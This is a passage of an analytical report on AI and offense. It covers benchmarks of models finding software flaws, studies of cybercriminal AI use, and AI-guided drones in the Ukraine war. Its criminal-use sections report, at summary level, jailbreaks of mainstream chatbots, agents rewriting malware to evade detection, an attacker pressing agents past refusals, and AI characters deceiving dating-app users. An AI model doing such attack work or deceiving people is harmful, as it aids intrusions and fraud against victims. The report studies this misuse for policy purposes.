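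XBOW, which sells automated security testing of live websites, had early access to Mythos Preview and compared it with other models. Albert Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 on XBOW's test, and 55% fewer when both models could read the website's source code. This is a substantial improvement at finding flaws as well as using them. But Mythos Preview was so expensive that other models could do better at equal cost by working for longer. XBOW also found that access to the live website mattered more than access to the source code, another result that favors the product it sells.

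### Model or scaffold

Running one model in two scaffolds is a more direct way to separate the effects. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) did this in June for one kind of flaw, a missing permission check that lets one user open another's records. Semgrep scored each system on precision *P*, the share of its reports that were real, and recall *R*, the share of the known flaws that it found. It combined them into

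**F1 = 2PR / (P + R)**

which is high only if both are high. GPT-5.5 scored 61% in Semgrep's own scaffold, which lists the places where a user can request data and directs the model to each one. In a general-purpose scaffold it scored 20%. GLM-5.2 scored 39% with little more than a prompt, so a cheap open-weight model beat a frontier model that lacked the specialised scaffold and lost to the same model when it had one.

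The security consultancy SRLabs got a similar result with a small Qwen model running on a laptop. With the right scaffold, the model produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6 on a financial app and a voting app. However, the number of findings is weak evidence of how many were real.

A scaffold's advantage doesn't last long if models improve quickly. In August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6% with only a guided prompt, slightly more than the best combination of model and scaffold in June. Individual scores are noisy, since GLM-5.2 fell from 39% in June to 26.8% in August. Still, two months of progress at the frontier seems to have improved results about as much as Semgrep's scaffold did. Users can combine the two, so the best results will probably come from a strong model in a good scaffold.

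### A fair test

A fair comparison would give every model the same code, without hints, and choose code whose flaws the models could not have seen in training. It would record every report, including the wrong ones, and ask people to check them. It would also count the cost of checking:

**cost per confirmed flaw = (model fees + number of reports × cost of checking each) ÷ confirmed flaws**

In Z.ai's own results, reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But in CyberGym, the model is given a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it, so the score doesn't measure how well the model finds unknown flaws. Epoch AI also considers CyberGym scores too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models.

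Semgrep's August test is better because the models had to find the missing permission checks themselves, though it covers only one kind of flaw and tells the models what to look for:

| Model | Reports that were real | Known flaws found | Model fees per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 58.8% | $0.44 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.3% | 24.4% | $0.33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6% | 13.9% | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 14.3% | $1.04 |
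| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% | $0.02 |

The open-weight models were usually right when they reported a flaw, but missed most of the flaws. GLM-5.3 matched Opus 4.8 at a seventh of the price, but found less than a quarter as many flaws as Opus 5.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, published in November 2026, comes closest to a fair test. It had seven models search compiled parts of Windows for any flaws they could find, and people then checked the models' reports. OpenAI's Sol found 116 distinct flaws, Anthropic's Opus 56 and xAI's Grok 25, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. OpenAI's Luna found only four, although GPT-5.6 Luna had come second in Semgrep's August test. Searching was a large part of the difficulty, as each model inspected, on average, only 9% to 27% of the functions in a target.

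DeepSeek's model was by far the cheapest, at $11 per flaw against an average of $105. It found 19 flaws, which by the benchmark's estimate would earn more in rewards from software companies than the 25 Grok found. About four-fifths of the flaws it reported were real, as with Sol and Opus, compared with 47% to 60% for each of the other four models. If an expert charged $100 to check each report, DeepSeek's cost per flaw would rise from $11 to about $130. Checking would then make up most of the cost, so a model with few false alarms could be worth a much higher price.

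As in AISI's simulated network attack, extra runs of a cheap model help much only if its failures are random. If GLM-5.3's misses in Semgrep's August test were random, six runs would find about 59% of the flaws, as many as one run of Opus 5, for half the model fees. Even if no false alarm were repeated between runs, about three-quarters of the combined reports would be real flaws, a similar share to Opus 5's. Semgrep planned to run GLM-5.3 repeatedly, which could help show whether it misses the same flaws each time.

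A low discovery rate also matters less to attackers than to defenders. An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so a model that finds a seventh of the flaws could be enough if the attacker can build the attack. A defender relying on the same model would leave the other six-sevenths unfixed.

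## Which AI tools cybercriminals use

Criminals rarely need a previously unknown software flaw. The hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report relied mostly on stolen passwords, out-of-date software and deceptive messages. Laboratory tests of how well models find flaws are therefore a poor guide to which models criminals choose. Underground forums, AI developers' records, and files that attackers have left on other people's computers provide more direct evidence, but all of it is partial. Some criminals don't post on forums, each developer can see only its own customers, and attackers who leave files behind may be more careless than most.

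### What criminals told each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for discussions of AI. Their sample has 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

Two researchers read about 3,200 of these threads. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread evenly across topics, and used an open-weight model to select the rest as likely to be about writing code with AI. Reading only the model's selections would have misled them, because other uses of AI were far more common than writing code in the random samples.

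The study compares the forums with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a Japanese animated series, AI agents do the work of a whole criminal gang, and one person can run them alone. In "vibercrime", coding assistants make it easier to become a cybercriminal, but the business stays much the same. The second name comes from "vibe coding", describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it.

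By the end of 2025, even the term "vibercrime" seemed exaggerated. Forum members mostly used AI to fill websites with text that attracts search traffic and advertising money, to run social media bots, and to chat with the targets of romance scams. Some of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new security flaw, and no market for AI agents that could run a criminal's servers or move stolen money.

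Beginners gained little from AI because they could already get ready-made attack programs, which worked better than AI-written code they couldn't fix. People who could already program saved some time, much as they would in an ordinary job. But AI didn't speed up the slowest step. Cybercriminals spend much of their effort on administration, avoiding detection and getting money out, and few need to write much original code.

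The forums in the study are open to anyone, so they provide little evidence about closed groups, organised crime or state hackers. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had greatly helped these people, tools and tutorials would have appeared on the forums, as they did for earlier techniques. This argument is good for beginners' tools but weaker for methods that are profitable only while they stay secret. The sample also ends before most known cases of AI agents breaking into networks.

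### Criminal AI products

From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots built for crime, of which WormGPT is the best known. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to them and almost no reports of success. When one of these products closed, its self-described developers admitted that it was just a chatbot without restrictions. They had used GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, and said anyone could get the same results or better from ChatGPT with its safeguards bypassed.

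Interest in these products faded from early 2024, and forum members tried to misuse mainstream chatbots instead. By the end of that year, they were complaining that any way around the safeguards stopped working within a week or even a few days. Some turned to open-weight models, which they could run on their own computers without anyone updating the safeguards, but found them slower, less useful and demanding of hardware. Forum members seem to have preferred closed models when they could get around the safeguards. The researchers conclude that safeguards can be defeated by determined people but still hold back beginners.

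For fake nude images, however, small specialised models were already good enough. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for a picture or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see whether safeguards work, since people will pay for an image only if they can't easily make it themselves. Making such images became much easier in early 2026, when a mainstream product, the Grok image generator on the social network X, let users make sexualised pictures of real people with very few restrictions.

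### Two cases from Anthropic's records

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In the hacking cases, the hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of these cases involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Anthropic chose the cases in the report because they were notable or new, so they don't represent typical misuse.

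In one case, suspected Russian spies, whom Anthropic links to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. When security products began to detect the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The human operators stepped in mostly to adjust the agents' instructions.

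A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it, broke into a software provider and then took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another attack, suspected affiliates went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

The affiliates also stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a paid AI service, and used them to run further attacks at the victims' expense. Many legitimate customers choose open-weight models because they are cheap, but price gives criminals no reason to do the same when they can use Claude for free. Demand for stolen access is strong enough to support other frauds. One group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model,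 and stole their Claude logins to sell to other resellers.

### Why the best models are missing

Perhaps these criminals didn't need a better model. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that AI mainly let people use familiar techniques faster and against more victims at once. If less capable models can already do such work about as well as it can be done, Mythos would add little.

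But perhaps criminals couldn't get the best models or use them for attacks. Mythos isn't open to the public, and Anthropic has added safeguards that greatly limit its models' usefulness for attacks. At least one gang wanted a better model than it had. Its Russian-speaking members, who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. They tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed. One ambitious gang doesn't show what most criminals want, but its efforts are hard to explain if Opus already did everything it needed.

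Timing explains part of the pattern. Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April 2026, so for the first four months of the period, a criminal who used the latest Opus model was using the best Claude model on sale. Counting attacks made with it in those months as evidence that old or cheap models are enough would be misleading.

The absence of Fable cases may also be partly chance. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tenth of all requests went to Fable and that criminals chose models as other customers do. The chance that none of ten unrelated cases involved Fable would then be about 35%.

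Better evidence will come once criminals can download a model that fully matches Mythos Preview. If they adopt it quickly and do much more damage, lack of access was probably holding them back.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, selected because they had enough detail to compare against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Most of the account holders used Claude to prepare for attacks rather than to carry them out. About two-thirds had used it to develop malicious software, while only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into.

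The analysis gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. But they also saw more users turning to Claude after they had already entered a network, which suggests that at least some of the rise was real.

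The scores don't measure damage. Each score is the sum of its parts, whereas expected harm is the product of its factors, so someone who builds a dangerous program but never uses it can still get a substantial score. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to catch such people before anyone came to harm.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques didn't matter much either. The group whose largely automated attacks Anthropic had described in November 2025 received the highest score, 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but differed from them in its scaffold.

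### Logs that attackers left behind

Security researchers at OALABS got their evidence from a friend whose server an attacker had taken over to launch further attacks. The friend copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine, according to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The files included more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, so the Claude sessions presumably used less capable models.

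The attacker had little skill. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he often gave only vague instructions and Claude worked out the rest. Safeguards stopped him only occasionally, and he broke into at least 14 companies.

He then asked the agents how to make money from the stolen data. They refused these requests most often, though he eventually got a list of suggestions. Help Net Security notes that nothing in the logs confirms he earned anything. The case is strong evidence that an agent can do the technical work for a person who doesn't understand it, but much weaker evidence that such a person can run a profitable crime, since getting paid was already one of the hard parts.

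Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected logs from many attackers and found that existing skill largely determined how much AI helped them. One novice, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, had a model write software for flooding targets with traffic. It produced a basic version but then began to object, and he struggled to get any further. A more experienced bulk emailer had AI build a system for tens of millions of addresses, but a substantial share of the sessions was spent fixing problems caused by the AI's earlier changes. The most skilled people built effective attack platforms or found previously unknown flaws to report or sell.

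Talos looked at how well the attackers' tools worked, while Anthropic's score reflects how worrying an account is, whether or not the attack succeeds. The Talos finding therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak correlation that Guru and colleagues found.

Talos also concluded that safeguards gave little protection, but Hughes and colleagues found that they slowed people down. Both could be right, because someone who gives up after a few refusals may complain on a forum but will leave few logs of successful work.

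Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), which reported on the Talos research before its release, says that hackers of every skill level used mostly closed models. But Talos studied logs from computers running products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so its search would easily miss a criminal who ran an open-weight model with different software.

### Attacks with open-weight models

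Confirmed attacks with open-weight models are harder to find than the models' popularity would suggest. The July 2026 attack on Taiwan looks like one at first. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the digital ministry confirmed an attack from overseas on government agencies, in which hackers combined manual work with AI agents. The Israeli security company Dream had recovered what it said were the complete working files of such a campaign.

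Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* cites a Financial Times report that the attackers got into at least 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once.

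"Fully autonomous" is an overstatement. The ministry itself described some of the work as manual, and Cris Thomas of Semgrep told Blanchard and Satter that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective.

The attackers built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two open-source agent platforms. Both are scaffolds that can work with either closed or open-weight models, and Blanchard and Satter don't identify the model used. The case is good evidence that attackers now use free scaffolds against governments, but it doesn't show that they used an open-weight model. An attack on Thailand's finance ministry that month presents the same problem. It also relied on Hermes, according to *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, by the security firm Hunt.io.

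OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, claims more directly that Chinese hackers, some of them state-linked, more than doubled their attacks by using DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, though the hackers may have used its online service instead. The entry is an AI-written summary of press reports, and it says the hackers also used Claude Code and ChatGPT, so DeepSeek may explain only part of the increase. Even if attacks doubled, successful attacks may not have.

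Talos saw one attacker switch from a model with safeguards to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Uncensored versions are usually open-weight models that someone has retrained to stop refusing. If this is common, open-weight models could matter a great deal to criminals as a fallback while accounting for little of their total use.

Confirmed cases are scarce partly because of who can look for them. Anthropic can search its own records for hackers and publish what it finds, but nobody has comparable records of what people do with a model on their own computers. Counts of known cases will therefore overstate the importance of closed models.

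### Fraud and impersonation

A dating-app fraud that Anthropic uncovered gives an idea of the scale AI makes possible. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 characters run by Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Matching that output would take about 350 people, each sending one message a minute for eight hours every day.

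Claude couldn't make video calls, so the studio still recruited real people for them and mixed these workers in with the AI characters, about one person for every three characters. A small model from another developer suggested replies for the workers to send. The studio used Claude for open-ended conversation and a cheaper model for a narrow task, as many legitimate businesses do. Users paid to keep chatting, but Anthropic doesn't say how much they lost in total.

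Crime statistics, such as the FBI's total for business email scams, have the opposite weakness, because they record the money lost without isolating the effect of AI. Even a perfect count of losses from AI-assisted fraud would overstate what AI added. Suppose fraudsters using cloned voices steal $100 million in a year, and would have stolen $70 million with ordinary phone calls. The loss due to AI is then $30 million. Recorded cases can also understate AI's role, since a victim may never learn that a convincing voice was computer-generated.

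The forums contain little first-hand evidence about voice and video impersonation of companies. Most discussions repeated news stories, and Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups carry out this kind of fraud. One forum member who sold sexual content claimed to answer customers in a cloned voice and, occasionally, to appear on live video with a fake face.

AI has also made some frauds less profitable. Romance scammers complained that potential victims were turning to chatbots for company, and that the rest had become suspicious after seeing so much automated content. Some scammers responded by advertising that a real person would reply, and charging more for it.

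### More criminals, more output or more skill

There is strong evidence that AI has increased individual criminals' output, at least for those who use agents. Examples include the dating-app studio, the ShinyHunters affiliates, and a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) whom Anthropic caught in the spring of 2026. Working alone with stolen API keys, the hacktivist attacked 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist also built a search engine for looking up people affiliated with a political movement and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data. Anthropic selected its most striking cases, so the average gain is probably much smaller.

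Whether AI has raised criminals' skill depends on what counts as skill. The OALABS attacker didn't learn much about hacking, but he achieved what would once have required a lot of knowledge. The novice with the televisions did not. The forums of 2025 and the cases of 2026 probably differ partly because forum members mostly copied code from chatbots and had to fix it themselves, while an agent can run the code, detect errors and try again.

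People with some training seem to benefit more reliably from AI. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group that Anthropic banned were computing undergraduates. One of the group's automated systems flagged more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month.

There is little evidence that AI has increased the number of cybercriminals. The number of banned accounts is not a reliable measure, because one person can open many accounts and detection improves over time. Forum members complained of falling traffic and an ageing, less active membership, though some members may have moved to Telegram or Discord. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI could create criminals indirectly, if programmers who lose their jobs to it turn to fraud. Anxiety about such job losses rose sharply on the forums from mid-2025, but the study doesn't show that anyone turned to crime as a result.

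Most of the documented gains came from frontier developers' closed models, which were cheap mainly for criminals who stole access or bought it from resellers. Because the models were closed, developers could still cut these criminals off, as Anthropic did with the dating-app studio and the hacktivist.

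## Small AI models on military drones

The AI model that guides a drone to its target runs entirely on a small computer inside the drone, so there is no account for its developer to ban. It is also far less advanced than frontier models. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes such systems, says they are very different from the AI in the data centres that power Claude. Drones in Ukraine are weaker evidence for the diffusion view than they appear, because cheap drones had transformed the war before AI guided many of them. The effect of cheap AI is therefore smaller than the effect of cheap drones.

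### What the onboard model does

Most small strike drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot wears goggles that show what the drone's camera sees, steers by radio, and crashes the drone and its explosive into the target. The radio link is least reliable near the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes portable jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even without jamming, the link can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck at 50 km/h travels about 28 to 42 metres.

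Onboard AI takes over for this last stretch. In a test NPR's reporter watched outside Kyiv, the pilot flew towards a car on a dirt road, selected it on a screen and let go of the controls. The model recognised the car in the camera image and tracked it as it moved, while other software steered the drone into it. The Fourth Law's system controls roughly the last 500 metres. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar gives a range of 100 to 1,000 metres for Ukrainian systems generally. In all these cases, a person chooses the target.

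Software does more on the larger "middle-strike" drones, which reach targets up to about 200 km behind the front. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, these drones find their position without GPS by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images. An operator flies the drone at first. Once it reaches a designated area, the software looks for military equipment and locks on to what it recognises. Ukraine's defence ministry says a human still decides to carry out each strike, but that person may be approving an area and a type of target rather than a particular truck.

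### Why small models suit the job

A drone has to analyse 30 or more images a second on a chip cheap enough to lose when the drone explodes. A much larger model in a data centre would not help, because the drone cannot reach it once jamming has cut the radio link. The task is also narrow, so The Fourth Law's model only has to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects.

Bondar told Breaking Defense that Ukrainian developers at first wanted one huge system that could do everything. They found that small models were cheaper to train and easier to update. Small models were also more accurate on drone footage than a single general model, because a tank filmed from a high-altitude reconnaissance drone looks different from one filmed from an FPV drone a few metres above the ground. The type of camera and the sector of the front also make a difference.

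Most of the developers retrained free, openly available vision models on footage from the war. Teams including volunteers labelled the footage according to common standards, and the government set up a protected system where approved companies can train on it. The footage stays on government computers, and only the finished model leaves, in encrypted form. More than 100 companies were using this kind of data by June 2026, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. UNITED24 Media reports that foreign developers can train on millions of labelled frames from combat missions through a related platform.

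Footage is therefore the scarce resource. Anyone can download the starting model, and training it takes little computing power compared with training a language model. Bondar reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but takes much longer to reproduce encrypted software. Secret footage isn't indispensable, though, since the Ukrainian company ZIR System trained its target-recognition model on publicly available data.

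These vision models come from a separate line of research that never needed training on the scale of frontier models. They aren't older copies of those models, so the lag between closed and open-weight language models has little bearing here. A law that covered only the largest training runs would miss them, as it would have missed DeepNude.

### Success rates and the cost of a hit

Bondar's study, which has the most widely quoted figures on AI guidance, found that the guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukrainian forces could then often achieve an objective with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The second finding mostly restates the first, since a 12% hit rate means about eight drones per hit.

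Her figures come from dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, who want to sell or promote these systems, not from a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without AI. Units may also save their AI-guided drones for missions that suit the drones, which would make them look more effective than they are. Hits are a generous measure of success, because the software can reliably guide a drone to a tank but not to the weak point in its armour.

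Much of the benefit of AI guidance goes to people who would otherwise be poor pilots. Highly skilled pilots already hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time without AI, so they would gain much less than the average pilot. Flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, but according to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use the guidance in 30 minutes to a day.

The cost per hit is

**(price of drone + price of AI module) ÷ chance of success**

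Azhnyuk's company told Bondar that its module, a camera and a small computer with software, cost around $50 to $100. In the next table, the $500 drone price and the exact success rates are assumptions, though the rates fall within Bondar's ranges.

| | Chance of success | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot, no AI | 15% | 6.7 | $3,300 |
| Skilled pilot, no AI | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
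| AI guidance, $50 module | 75% | 1.3 | $730 |
| AI guidance, $100 module | 75% | 1.3 | $800 |

The module can be worth its price even if Bondar's figures are wrong. A $50 module adds a tenth to the price of a $500 drone, so it pays for itself if the success rate also rises by a tenth, from 15% to 16.5%. If the true rate with AI were only 30%, a hit would cost about $1,800, slightly more than half the cost without the module.

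Published prices for other drones are higher. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* in November that Ukraine had allocated around €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026, or about €3,300 each. That average includes long-range models, so it doesn't show what a small FPV drone costs. But a cheap module is easier to justify on a more expensive drone.

This case is awkward for the frontier view because a model that fits on an expendable chip seems to have made success several times more likely and allowed more people to make a competent attempt.

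### Cheap drones came before cheap AI

Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI guidance, a number equal to about 0.5% of that production. If every drone had attacked a target, and 75% of those with AI and 15% of the rest had succeeded, the AI-guided drones would have made about 2.5% of the hits. Many of the 2 million were reconnaissance drones, and Bondar cautioned that the number with AI might be much higher than 10,000. Still, human pilots must have been responsible for nearly all of what small drones achieved that year.

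Drones as a whole account for most battlefield casualties and strikes, by several estimates. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties to small drones. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, puts drones' share of casualties near the front at 75% to 85%. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September 2026 that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). These figures count every kind of drone, including those that a pilot steers all the way, although people sometimes cite such figures as evidence of the power of AI.

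Increased production explains much of the growth. Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, while more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Ukraine's forces used over 200,000 drones a month that year. Better guidance could not have had an effect on that scale, because a success rate can't rise above 100%.

Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense calculated that this would increase killing power twelvefold, which seems far too high. If half the drones became four times as likely to hit and the other half didn't change, the total number of hits would rise 2.5-fold.

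### The change by 2026

AI guidance has since become common. According to Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Ukraine began using it on a large scale on FPV drones in 2025 and on middle-strike drones in 2026. Starting that spring, middle-strike drones attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe considers the middle-strike drones the more important development, although Ukraine makes only tens of thousands of them a year, compared with millions of FPVs.

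The Hornet is a middle-strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Each costs under $10,000 to produce, according to Horowitz and colleagues. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months against targets inside Russia, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance. Ukraine therefore used about as many Hornets in one summer as all the AI-enhanced drones it had begun buying in 2024.

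The government also began testing rival systems against each other. A Russian-language report by Александр (2026), *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением*, describes a trial of drones from seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, which required at least two hits in three attempts.

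This agrees fairly well with Bondar's figures. A system with a chance *p* of hitting would pass with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 75%, that probability is 84%, so on average about six of seven such systems would pass. If every system hit only half the time, six or more of the seven would pass in about one trial in 16. But the trial took place on a test range, and the manufacturers knew what kind of target to expect.

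### What share of strikes use AI

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the share of Ukrainian strikes that use AI. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but it doesn't give the starting number. If the total number of strikes stayed the same, a January share of 1% would have grown to 10% by September, and a share of 5% would have grown to 50%.

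The Hornet figures give a rough minimum for the share of Ukraine's drones that use AI. Ten thousand drones in three months is about 1.7% of what Ukraine used in the same length of time at its 2025 rate, or 0.4% of a quarter of the 9 million it planned to buy in 2026. How much higher the actual share is depends almost entirely on how many short-range FPV drones have AI and how often their pilots switch it on.

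The answer also depends on what counts as AI. Rozouvan cites a Russian security source as saying that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia follow pre-programmed routes to their targets, while people still control some of those sent against the most valuable targets. Following a stored route doesn't require a model that recognises anything. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone reportedly behind up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries by early 2025, flew part of its route by itself but relied mainly on an operator for the final approach.

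AI probably guides most Hornet strikes and a growing minority of drone strikes overall. Fully autonomous drones, which find and choose their own targets, are much rarer. Ukraine's Arms Monitor says in a profile of The Fourth Law that such drones are not yet widespread on the battlefield, despite the hype.

AI's effect on the course of the war is even harder to judge. Horowitz and colleagues credit the growth of drone operations for much of Ukraine's success in retaking 78 square miles in five days in February 2026. An analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* thinks better use of drones partly explains Ukraine's improved position, but that combining them properly with infantry and artillery explains much more of it. Similarly, factories made their largest gains from electrification after managers reorganised the work.

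### Cables instead of AI

Ukrainian and Russian forces also avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds as the drone flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture, so there is no radio signal to jam. Fibre-optic drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

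That is a large share for a technology that needs no AI, and it raises some doubt about how much of the AI-guided drone's advantage depends on AI. Bondar compared AI guidance with ordinary radio control, but a fairer comparison in 2026 would be with a cable, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. If cables brought most of the same improvement, AI would add much less than the jump from 15% to 75%.

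But cables don't solve every problem that AI does. The pilot still needs skill, particularly against a moving vehicle, and must fly each drone all the way to the target. The cable's length also limits the drone's range, which rules out a strike 200 km away. The two methods can therefore coexist, with cables most useful near the front and AI beyond the cables' reach.

Some people who have flown these drones are less impressed with them than the manufacturers are. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, joined enthusiastically but left disillusioned, largely because jamming defeated so many of the drones. Axe replies that AI guidance has since largely solved this problem. The National Guard's choice of cables suggests that he may be overstating the progress, at least for short flights.

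Breaking Defense reports that Russia introduced AI guidance on its Lancet drone and then apparently abandoned it, and that early Ukrainian versions were not yet practical weapons. Russian crews now paint vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse the recognition software, and both armies use inflatable tanks and other decoys. An opponent who keeps changing how trucks look can make recognising them harder than it seems, which leaves more room for better models to help. Developers have to retrain their models on new footage to keep up, which favours whoever gets the footage soonest and not necessarily whoever has the largest model.

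### Russia and the spread to others

In Russia's programme, the AI can cost little even when the drone is expensive. On 2 December 2026 Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that guided themselves. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia began developing this technology in 2023 and that some of its designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. The systems run on widely available parts, including a small hobbyist computer or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. A jet-powered version of the Shahed, Russia's main long-range attack drone, costs $100,000 to $150,000, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 chief details new defences against Russian jet drones* (2026). A $100 computer would add 0.1% or less to that price.

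The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia is using Kyiv as a testing range. Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against the city in daylight over 48 hours, although they are more effective at night. He thinks daylight helps Russia calibrate cameras and guidance software, and that residents' videos then show what the drones hit. Luzghin is inferring Russia's motives, but his explanation fits the importance of battlefield data to both sides.

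Armed drones have also spread far beyond this war. Molloy says that three countries had them in 2010, more than 40 in 2024, and 118 today. The last jump is so large that the counts probably use different definitions, but the number has clearly risen. A country that has armed drones doesn't necessarily have AI guidance for them.

Armed groups can use drones without AI. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters during the battle for Mosul about ten years ago. AI guidance would help such a group mainly by reducing the skill its pilots need. Resistance to jamming would matter less against a police force or poorly equipped army with few jammers. There is much less evidence that armed groups already use onboard AI than that Russia and Ukraine do.

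It would be difficult to keep the technology from armed groups, because much of it has civilian roots. Azhnyuk used to sell cameras that watched pets and threw them treats, and the American drone maker Skydio first developed its tracking software to film athletes. The models that developers build on are free, and the computers that run them have many ordinary uses. A group would still need explosives, reliable drones and someone able to make the parts work together. These requirements, along with arms rules and anti-drone defences, probably limit a group more than access to a model does.

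### What the most advanced models add

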